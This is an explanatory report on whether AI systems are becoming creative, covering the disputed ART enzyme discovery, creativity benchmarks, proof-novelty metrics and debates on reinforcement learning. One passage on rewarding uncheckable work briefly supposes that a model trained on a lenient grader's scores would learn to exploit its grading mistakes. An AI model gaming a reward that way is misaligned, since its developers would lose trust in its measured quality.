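Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and between 3 and 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. Constantin reports that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them. But Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody has shown that the system edits genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

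#### The team in Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). He said he had first come across the enzymes in 2022, in viruses with unusually large genomes, and that his team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year, he said, but had not published anything.

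The team had also used Claude regularly to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it unpublished information about the enzymes. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), the real issue for him was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his team's work.

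Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biologists had no access to those transcripts. In October, Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved much more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied.

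#### Why it is hard to assign the credit

Anthropic's statements about the human role differ. Its announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report says that the search ran without human intervention, but that the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are compatible if "found" refers only to the 21 hours of searching. The molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein, quoted in Recul, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and said that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts in the field direct them.

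Outsiders cannot yet compare the two sets of findings because Mestre's drafts are private. If the drafts contain what he says, his team saw the repeats before Anthropic did, though Anthropic was the first to describe them publicly. Claude could still have found them independently. If Anthropic's account of its training data is accurate, its denial rules out one way the Copenhagen work could have reached Claude. But knowledge can spread before formal publication. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

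The session transcripts suggest that the discovery was independent, since they show an agent noticing the repeats in the DNA itself. Yoon and colleagues also linked this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But the transcripts can't rule out that something in the training data made this pattern seem worth reporting. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to inspect the training data and Mestre's dated drafts.

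Where Claude got the idea matters more to a forecaster than who had it first. If Claude noticed the pattern without help, it did within a day what specialists had done earlier, which is evidence of ability even if the finding was not new. If information from Copenhagen had reached it, the result would mostly show that Claude can recognize what others have found. It would also help to know how many of the other 18 reports proved useful.

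### What records of use show

Disputed cases like this one are rare compared with everyday use of AI in science. In a January 2026 report, OpenAI counted nearly 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, up 47% in a year. It classed a message as advanced if it was research-oriented and needed at least graduate-level expertise to answer. The messages came from about 1.3 million users, or six or seven a week from each. These users sent almost twelve times as many messages about coding as typical users did.

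The figures come from OpenAI's analysis of private conversations, so outsiders can't check them. They also measure how often people asked for help, not whether the answers were good. OpenAI has also published case studies of successful help from GPT-5. In one, the model's explanation of data on immune cells matched results that the laboratory had already confirmed. Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* quotes the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who objected that the studies gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. The studies also didn't test what would have happened with a different approach. The astrophysicist Ryan Foley was impressed by the mathematics but said, "Humans are creative; AI is responsive."

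Publication records are more independent of the companies. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI-assisted papers covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers toward subjects that already have plenty of data.

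Productive and well-funded scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the study does not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Because its records go back to 1980, much of the AI it covers is older software, such as image classifiers, which makes it only indirect evidence about research agents. Language models could narrow research in another way, by giving many scientists similar ideas.

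A study of language models in particular found a different pattern. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in papers on three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. Authors who started using language models posted more papers afterward, by about a third on one server and more than half on the other two. They also cited more varied earlier work. Both studies can be right, since a researcher can read more widely and still choose the same topics as everyone else.

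## Direct measurements of creativity and originality

Language models' creativity has risen less uniformly than their exam and mathematics scores. Models that know more tend to write stories that people prefer and to connect unrelated ideas more reliably. Between 2025 and 2026, the best models also became much better at paid freelance projects. But their answers tend to vary less when they are asked the same open question repeatedly, and models from different companies have started to give more similar answers. Checking whether anyone has had an idea before is harder still, and the few attempts to automate it don't work well yet.

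### Tests designed for people

Psychologists distinguish divergent thinking, coming up with many different ideas, from convergent thinking, finding the one idea that fits. A standard test of divergent thinking is the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for an object such as a shoe. In the Remote Associates Test, which measures convergent thinking, people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake".

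In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program then turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Words with similar uses have arrows that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are:

DAT score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words

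If three words form pairs with cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average distance is 0.8 and the score is 80.

Models do about as well as people on this test. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. But *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger study, with 9,198 people, in which people scored slightly higher than models.

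In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase and Hanel (2025) gave the Alternative Uses Task to 14 models of early 2025, and all of them beat the average person. But only 0.28% of the models' answers were as good as the top 10% of human answers, which suggests that the models' answers varied less in quality than people's.

It is doubtful that these tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) notes that GPT-3 could reproduce material from psychology journals and test manuals, so a model may have seen the test before. Some tests also give credit for the number of ideas, which, as *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) points out, means little for a system that produces text easily. A program can also score high on the DAT without being creative. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple one that keeps adding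 the word farthest from those it has already chosen, and it scored 94.1, far above the average person or model.

The evidence that the tests measure creativity in people is not strong either. DAT scores correlate with Alternative Uses scores at about 0.3 to 0.5. Alternative Uses scores correlate with people's creative achievements at only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in achievement. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between divergent thinking and creativity unproven in both humans and AI.

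### Which scores rise with general ability

Schapiro and colleagues tested whether creativity rises with exam-style ability by comparing models' scores on seven creativity benchmarks with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the 57-subject MMLU test. A positive correlation for a creativity benchmark means that models with higher MMLU-Pro scores tend to do better on it.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
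|---|---|
| Creative writing, ranked by users (Chatbot Arena) | 0.87 |
| Creative writing, judged by a language model (EQ-Bench) | 0.77 |
| Combining unrelated ideas (Kombine) | 0.61 |
| Short stories that must include certain elements (Mazur) | 0.47 |
| Scientific ideas from a single keyword (LiveIdeaBench) | 0.18 |
| Variety and quality of repeated answers (NoveltyBench) | −0.32 |
| Variety of repeated answers (Hivemind) | −0.59 |

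The benchmarks at the top reward a good individual answer, and the two at the bottom reward variety. This is good evidence that better exam results will bring better stories, but not that they will bring more varied ideas. Scores on LiveIdeaBench, the benchmark closest to research, are almost unrelated to general ability. However, other language models judge the ideas, and nobody carries them out. When researchers carried out AI-generated ideas in an earlier experiment, the ideas' ratings fell sharply.

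These correlations compare different models and do not follow progress over time. Some are based on fewer than 25 models, so their exact values are uncertain.

In the same comparison, models that did well on the Remote Associates Test also wrote better stories, but this link mostly disappeared once Schapiro and colleagues controlled for MMLU-Pro scores. A forecaster would therefore learn little from the test that they couldn't learn from an exam. The DAT did predict writing quality, even after accounting for general ability. None of the psychological tests predicted how varied a model's answers would be, even though the DAT gives higher scores for words that differ more from one another.

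### Combining unrelated ideas

Newer benchmarks try to test combinational creativity more directly. One of them, Kombine, comes from *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025; October 2026 version). The researchers gave 35 models and 75 people random pairs of things and three kinds of task.

The first task is to link the pair by a chain of facts. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through "Vincent", a song about Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*. The second is to find an analogy and use it to invent something. Claude Fable 5 compared barnacles on a blue whale to dust mites on a mattress. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model invented a drone that grooms whales. The third is to blend the two things into a new concept, which requires an abstract description that fits both.

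| Task | Valid answers from models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The models' lead is large, but the comparison favors them. They have learned an encyclopedia's worth of facts about people and places, and the human participants were online volunteers, not scientists or artists. Skipped questions counted as failures. A panel of three language models also judged the answers, and even when all three agreed, human judgments matched theirs only 75% of the time.

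Blending was hardest for models because they often failed to find a description that fit both of the original things. Asked to blend photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of plants. When a model found a valid description, it went on to describe a coherent new concept 97% of the time. Finding what two different things have in common is also an important part of building a theory, so this weakness may matter more for science than the other results.

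Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) test how many good connections a model can find. Their benchmark, CREATE, has 931 questions, such as how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been Kelly Piquet's partner. One answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen, her partner, both drove for the Toro Rosso team. Each connection earns points if it is true and specific. These points are multiplied by the connection's distance from the nearest one already counted, so twenty versions of the same link earn little more than one version would.

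GPT-5.5 scored highest, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, partly because it avoided answers that might be false, so caution can hide a model's ability to make connections. Telling models to "be creative" made little difference. More reasoning helped GPT-5-mini a lot but barely helped gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. In mathematics, by contrast, long reasoning had produced some of the largest gains.

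### Multiplying quality by novelty

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, measure creativity in programming, where software can check whether an answer works. Some of the 1,859 problems combine tasks from different areas. Others ban the usual solution, for example by forbidding a certain operator, so the model has to find another way. The score is

creativity = average of (quality × novelty).

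Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty runs from 0 to 3 and measures the program's distance from a reference program. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two programs' embeddings, plus the share of four-character sequences that the programs don't have in common.

Take three invented answers to one problem:

| Answer | Quality | Novelty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
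| Correct but routine | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Novel but wrong | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Correct and novel | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The creativity score is (0.2 + 0 + 1.5) / 3, or about 0.57. Averaging before multiplying would let the wrong answer's novelty raise the score, although that answer is useless. The average quality is 0.67 and the average novelty is 1.37, so the score would be 0.91.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models got more programs right, but the novelty of their programs stayed flat or fell. Their creativity scores still rose, because the gain in correctness outweighed any loss of novelty. A forecaster who saw only the creativity scores could easily mistake this rise for an increase in originality.

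Turning on reasoning mode helped models get around banned solutions but hardly helped them combine tasks. This makes sense if getting around a ban is mostly search, since a long chain of thought lets a model try several approaches and reject the ones that fail.

The benchmark measures a modest kind of novelty. A program can differ greatly from the reference and still be a textbook method, so the benchmark doesn't measure historical novelty or Boden's transformational creativity, which changes the rules themselves. Schapiro and colleagues describe transformational creativity as understudied in language models.

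### Constructions that a program can check

In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) try to make creativity necessary by using problems that no known method reliably solves. Each problem gives a law that an operation on a set must obey, as addition obeys x + y = y + x. An operation on a set with only one element obeys every law, because both sides of any equation are equal. They chose laws that no operation on a larger finite set can obey. The solver must either prove that no operation on an infinite set obeys the law or construct one that does.

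Software checks both kinds of answer, so nobody has to judge whether a construction is good. Because another program keeps generating new laws, researchers can always test a model on problems that did not exist when it was trained. Few creativity benchmarks have both advantages.

The results so far are poor. OpenAI's o3 proved 6 of 63 easy laws, or 9 with hints, although a simple rewriting program could solve all 63 in under five seconds. In a second run, o3 proved only one of those nine again. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini proved none of the easy laws, and no model solved any of 25 harder ones. Most of o3's attempted constructions had rules so strict that only a one-element set could satisfy them.

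These scores are weak evidence of how creative models are in late 2026. OpenAI released all three models in April 2025, more than a year before its newer models began to solve famous open problems. The harder laws also came from a group that leading automated provers had failed to settle, and some of them may have no infinite example for any solver to construct. Testing the latest models on new laws known to have a solution would be much more informative.

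### Original answers that are all alike

GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score in Schapiro and colleagues' study, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Such an unusual word may impress someone who reads one list, but not someone who reads all forty. Likewise, if a thousand researchers ask a model how to attack a problem, each may get an idea that is new to them, but their field gains only one idea if they all get the same one.

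Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute to this uniformity. Schapiro and colleagues compared five raw text predictors with versions that had this training. The instruction-trained versions averaged 81.4 on the DAT, compared with 77.4 for the raw predictors. But over 40 lists they used an average of only 97 different words, down from 296.

Answers from different companies' models have also become more alike. Patel and colleagues tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the Alternative Uses Task and on 100 open-ended requests from real users. They measured the distance between two companies' answers as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

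The downward trend is robust, since it appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models that Patel and colleagues tried. Its cause is less clear. They made a single embedding of each model's whole list of uses, so the lists could have become more alike in style or format as well as in content. They conclude that models are becoming less creative, but similarity alone can't show that, since two models may also agree when both have found an excellent answer.

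#### Is time always a river?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim about uniformity in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also found that answers to the same request were usually very similar, within one model and across models.

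*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, with many rarer images such as trains, glaciers and candles. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but it understated how dominant one image was. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time (0.805²). Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics in the paper, so it is not a typical example.

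Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence because answers to unrelated requests typically have a cosine of only about 0.1. But any two metaphors about time share a subject and a form. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a cosine of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of such pairs passed 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the first comparison implied.

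Nobody yet knows whether people would do better. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and a thousand people might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but could not use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

Prompts can reduce the uniformity somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

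Uniformity harms scientific discovery most when the obvious approach fails. One good idea is enough to prove a theorem, but if the idea is wrong, a thousand attempts at the same approach are little better than one. Graders of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad found that models often tried the same failed strategy four times.

### Can software score the novelty of a proof?

Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether its ideas are new. In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) try to measure novelty by estimating how hard each step of a proof would be to recover from Mathlib, Lean's main library. They give each step a recoverability score, α, between about 0.002 and 1. The score is the lower of two numbers, one for how easily an automated prover can rebuild the step and one for how closely its structure resembles material in Mathlib.

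The surprise of a step is −log α. Das and Banerjee average this over the whole proof, giving longer steps more weight, and then undo the logarithm:

proof perplexity = exp(weighted average of −log α)

If every step had α = 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. The highest possible score in their setup is 501.

The method gave a score of 388 to an August 2026 proof by Claude that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. It counted 2,032 of the proof's 2,399 steps as highly surprising.

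Encouragingly, the method flagged an inequality about matrices that Anthropic, in its own report, had singled out as the new idea. An automated prover could rebuild most of this step from known material, but the combination was unusual for the library.

The total score is much less convincing. It gives the maximum surprise to an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, only because nobody had added it to Mathlib. The weighting also means that the main idea, the inequality that Anthropic considered new, has almost no effect on the total. Its size is 150 units, while a technical step about the derivative of an integral has a size of nearly 65 million. Das and Banerjee say that their measure of surprising steps does not count new mathematical ideas.

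Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, takes a different approach with a program called AViD. It translates a paper's theorems into Lean and applies up to three tests:

1. Can Lean's standard automatic methods prove the theorem? If so, it is trivial.
2. Does the theorem already appear in Mathlib or in two large indexes of published results?
3. If it is in Mathlib, does the new proof use different lemmas from the known one?

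The triviality test gave the right answer on all 22 theorems for which the expected answer was clear. The other parts are much less reliable. AViD produced a Lean version for seven of ten real papers, and only four of those matched the original theorem. The indexes also miss many older results, so a rediscovered theorem from decades ago can look new.

More fundamentally, comparing lemmas can miss the differences between proofs that a mathematician would care about. Euclid and Euler proved in very different ways that there are infinitely many primes, but when Porto translated both proofs into Lean, each became a call to the same library theorem. A large distance between proofs can also be misleading, because a translator may have chosen different lemmas for the same idea.

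### What mathematicians recognized

Experts can see what these programs miss, especially when the idea is their own. Writing in Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer recognized a technique of his in two of OpenAI's October 2026 proofs. It replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer had used the technique in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. Both papers appear in the solutions to problems 207 and 335 on OpenAI's list, which Sauer said "could not be farther apart".

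This is good evidence of combinational creativity. The model found that an existing technique fitted two problems whose connection surprised even the person who knew the technique best. Mathematicians earn respect for doing the same. A program that compared lemmas might have marked the proofs down for relying on known work.

Other reactions concern the importance of the results. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, on the list. He had tried one of them many times with an earlier version of ChatGPT. Tim Santens had considered the result on the zeros of the zeta function "complete science fiction". These judgments are strong evidence of the results' value because both people knew the problems long before any AI company had a reason to promote them.

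The reactions are weaker evidence about how new the ideas are. Proofs and Prompts collected them within about three days and described them as the community's gut feeling. Henry Wilton had not yet read any of the proofs in detail and expected checking and digesting them to take months. He also objected that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems. If it chose ones that suited its model, the successes would make the model look more widely creative than it is. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are, which none of the proofs required.

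### Commissioned work

Most creative workers make things for clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work by giving them real freelance projects, many in design and media, that professionals had been paid to complete. An agent succeeds if judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise is as steep as those on many mathematics benchmarks, even though design briefs have no answer key. This makes it much harder to argue that recent progress is confined to problems with a single correct solution.

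The index measures whether a client could accept the work, and clients often want something competent and familiar. An animation in a well-known style can match the professional's version without containing a new idea. In CreativeBench's terms, the index shows a large rise in quality but doesn't measure novelty. It also scores each project separately, so if a thousand companies commissioned logos from the same model, every logo could pass despite looking like the others.

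## Theoretical reasons why problem-solving skill might or might not extend to creative work

Creativity tests have not settled whether models that solve harder problems will become more original, so forecasters also base arguments on how the models are built and trained. Some of their best-known arguments date from 2025, before AI systems had proved famous theorems, and now need to be restated.

### Rewarding what no program can mark

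Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can grade the answer, and no program can grade a new concept, a research direction or a novel. The checkability argument is that models will therefore keep improving at mathematics and code while their creative work falls behind.

Even in mathematics, a program can't grade everything that matters. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that correct results are fairly easy to produce but interesting ones are hard. If you multiply two huge numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is new and correct but worthless. Researchers decide what is interesting partly by taste and fashion, which are hard to put into a program.

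One reply is that people can grade the work. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that after learning to predict text, models commonly get a shorter round of reinforcement learning that rewards responses people rate highly. Because people are slow, a developer can also use a second model to predict their ratings. This second model can score a story or a research proposal, but it may give high scores to bad work. If it were as lenient as the AI graders of the 2025 Olympiad proofs, a model trained on its scores would learn to exploit the grading mistakes.

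Programs can also reward a new concept indirectly. Lean can check a theorem that a new definition helped to prove, even though it can't check whether the definition itself is fruitful. Training a model on that success also makes the model more likely to invent such definitions. This works only if the concept helps produce a result within a single attempt, so it wouldn't reward a research direction that takes ten years to produce one.

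Finally, skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty models before and after reinforcement learning. All twenty had trained on competition mathematics, and most had seen almost no physics in that training. The sixteen models that rarely reached the length limit before answering, even before the training, all became more reliable at physics, by about 3 percentage points on average. But a program can check physics answers too, so this is a small transfer from one checkable subject to another.

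A developer could test the checkability argument directly by giving one copy of a model extra training on only mathematics and code and leaving another copy unchanged. Experts would carry out research proposals from both copies and judge the results without knowing which copy wrote which proposal. If the extra training clearly improved the proposals, that would be evidence against the argument.

### Rejoining what others have written

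Another argument is that language models learn from existing text and so can only recombine what they have read, while important discoveries require more. The usual reply is that people also mostly recombine and explore, as Boden said of scientists. Two studies measure how well models go beyond their training examples.

#### Facts seen only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, connect discovery to the share of training examples that contain a fact found nowhere else in the training set. They call this share the monofact rate. In their study of materials, the "fact" is the set of elements a material contains. Four training examples might look like this:

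| Elements in the four examples | Monofact rate | Different sets ÷ examples |
|---|---|---|
| Iron–oxygen, four times | 0% | 25% |
| Iron–oxygen twice, silicon–oxygen twice | 0% | 50% |
| Iron–oxygen once, silicon–oxygen three times | 25% | 50% |

The theory uses an old statistical idea. If 30 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 30%. Likewise, a training set in which many facts appear only once suggests that many other facts are missing from it, so a well-calibrated model will give some probability to statements it has never read. Some of these statements will be discoveries, and the false ones will be hallucinations.

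Leaving out the error terms, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the expected probability of a discovery lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ.

Here μ is the monofact rate, α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible unseen statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are implausible. If μ is 0.3, α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, the probability is between 3% and 15%. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the formula can't yet give a real forecast.

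They tested the theory by training two small models on sets with different monofact rates. In one task, the model had to give a material's exact formula from its elements, its required properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition removed. The training materials came from a November 2024 database, and the test materials first appeared in a version from September 2025. In the other task, the model had to find the single edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of gene activity in three cell types.

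More one-off facts led to more discoveries in both tasks. For one model, the share of materials it found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8% as the monofact rate, the share of one-off facts, rose from 0 to 100%. The trend also appeared when every training set had the same diversity, but disappeared when the models trained on their data three or five times. On new materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries, as the theory predicts. If one plausible guess in ten is true, each discovery comes with nine false statements on average.

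These models did more than repeat their training data, since the correct materials were not in it. But the prompt named the elements, and people had already recorded every answer, so the models were exploring within known chemistry. The study also provides little evidence for a general talent for discovery. A model trained only on the DNA task did much worse at finding materials than one trained on materials, though DNA data with many one-off facts tended to help when combined with materials data.

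#### Planning the punchline

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* whether predicting one token at a time is itself an obstacle to creative work. One of their examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the joke has to think of it before choosing shoes and spies for the question.

They turned this into a task with a hidden network in which each "parent" is connected to several "children". The model sees examples of two children followed by their shared parent, and must produce new ones. Its score is

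creativity = number of different outputs that are both valid and new ÷ number of all outputs.

Suppose a model writes ten outputs. Two copy training examples, one is invalid, and two of the other seven are identical. That leaves six distinct outputs that are valid and new, for a score of 0.6.

Models trained to predict several tokens together scored higher and copied less than models trained to predict only the next token. Adding a random string to the start of each training example also helped. Given a new random string each time, a model produced varied outputs even when it always chose its most probable next token.

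Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as inefficient on these tasks, not incapable of learning them. Their models had to plan without writing the plan down. A reasoning model could write "sneakers" in its chain of thought and then build the question around it, so the obstacle may matter less for newer systems.

#### Ideas outside the existing space

Franceschelli and Musolesi make a narrower version of the recombination argument. They accept that agents can work between known examples (interpolation) and beyond them (extrapolation), but think agents lack "hyperpolation", the ability to add or drop one of the dimensions that define a field. For example, someone who has only seen flat shapes would need hyperpolation to think of a cube.

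Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, tried to turn such rule-changing into a procedure. A model separates a task's fixed requirements from its changeable assumptions, changes an assumption, and looks for solutions. With GPT-4o, this method did best on designing traffic control for a one-lane bridge and electricity prices that reduce peak demand. When proposing scientific hypotheses, the models sometimes found a meaningful rule change but didn't carry its consequences into the final hypothesis. The experiment shows that a model can change an assumption when told to, which is much easier than recognizing which assumption is holding back a field.

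An idea with no identifiable source would count against the recombination argument. The nearest case so far may be the construction in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But critics can describe almost any idea as a combination afterward. Even Kekulé's benzene ring can be described as carbon atoms combined with a familiar shape. The argument is testable only if someone specifies in advance what recombination could not produce. Franceschelli and Musolesi do this by listing a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style and a new non-Euclidean geometry as possible signs of transformational creativity.

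### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a text predictor new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only adds reliability, the original text predictor's abilities limit what the finished model can discover.

Researchers investigate this by comparing success in one attempt, called pass@1, with success in at least one of k attempts, called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

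pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Here is an invented test with two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B, which the original would almost certainly solve within 256 attempts.

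#### Evidence that it adds reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. The trained versions did better at small k, but the originals overtook them as k increased. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses can't fully explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

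Later studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and reports that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Yang looked for problems that the trained model could solve but the original had failed in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems where the reverse was true, these added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores.

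Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that most of a model's improvement from RL training came from a small share of its token choices. Training had raised its score on 120 contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two preferred different ones. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. A few tokens can still matter a great deal, since each affects everything written after it.

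#### Evidence that it can add more

There is a simple reason why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems that are far too hard. In a common method, the learning signal for each attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group.

If all sixteen attempts at an equation fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. The signal is therefore 0 for every attempt, and the model learns nothing from the equation.

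Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by first training models on a few of a teacher model's worked solutions to problems near the limit of the trained models' ability. Pass@256 then rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. But the new strategies came from the teacher, and the strongest existing model has no stronger one to learn from.

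A model can also solve harder problems by combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. One model trained this way scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains only if it had already seen two-part examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero, even after training, on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

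Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents that could search for information, before and after reinforcement learning. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the original agent never solved, and failed one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training added abilities, but only six questions changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six would be gains 11% of the time. Training did not change the number of mathematics problems the agent could solve.

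#### What the dispute means for discovery

Under the reliability view, training could still help models make discoveries. An open problem needs only one correct proof, and Lean can identify it among many failed attempts. If training raises the chance that an attempt finds a proof from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the proof was technically within the original model's range, but nobody would have found it. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether a solution is within a model's range depends on how many attempts are allowed.

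The view would be hard to defend if a model trained without a teacher reliably solved, with valid reasoning, many problems that its original version had failed to solve in a million attempts each. The models tested in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters and did not include those behind the 2026 proofs.

### The good student and the unasked question

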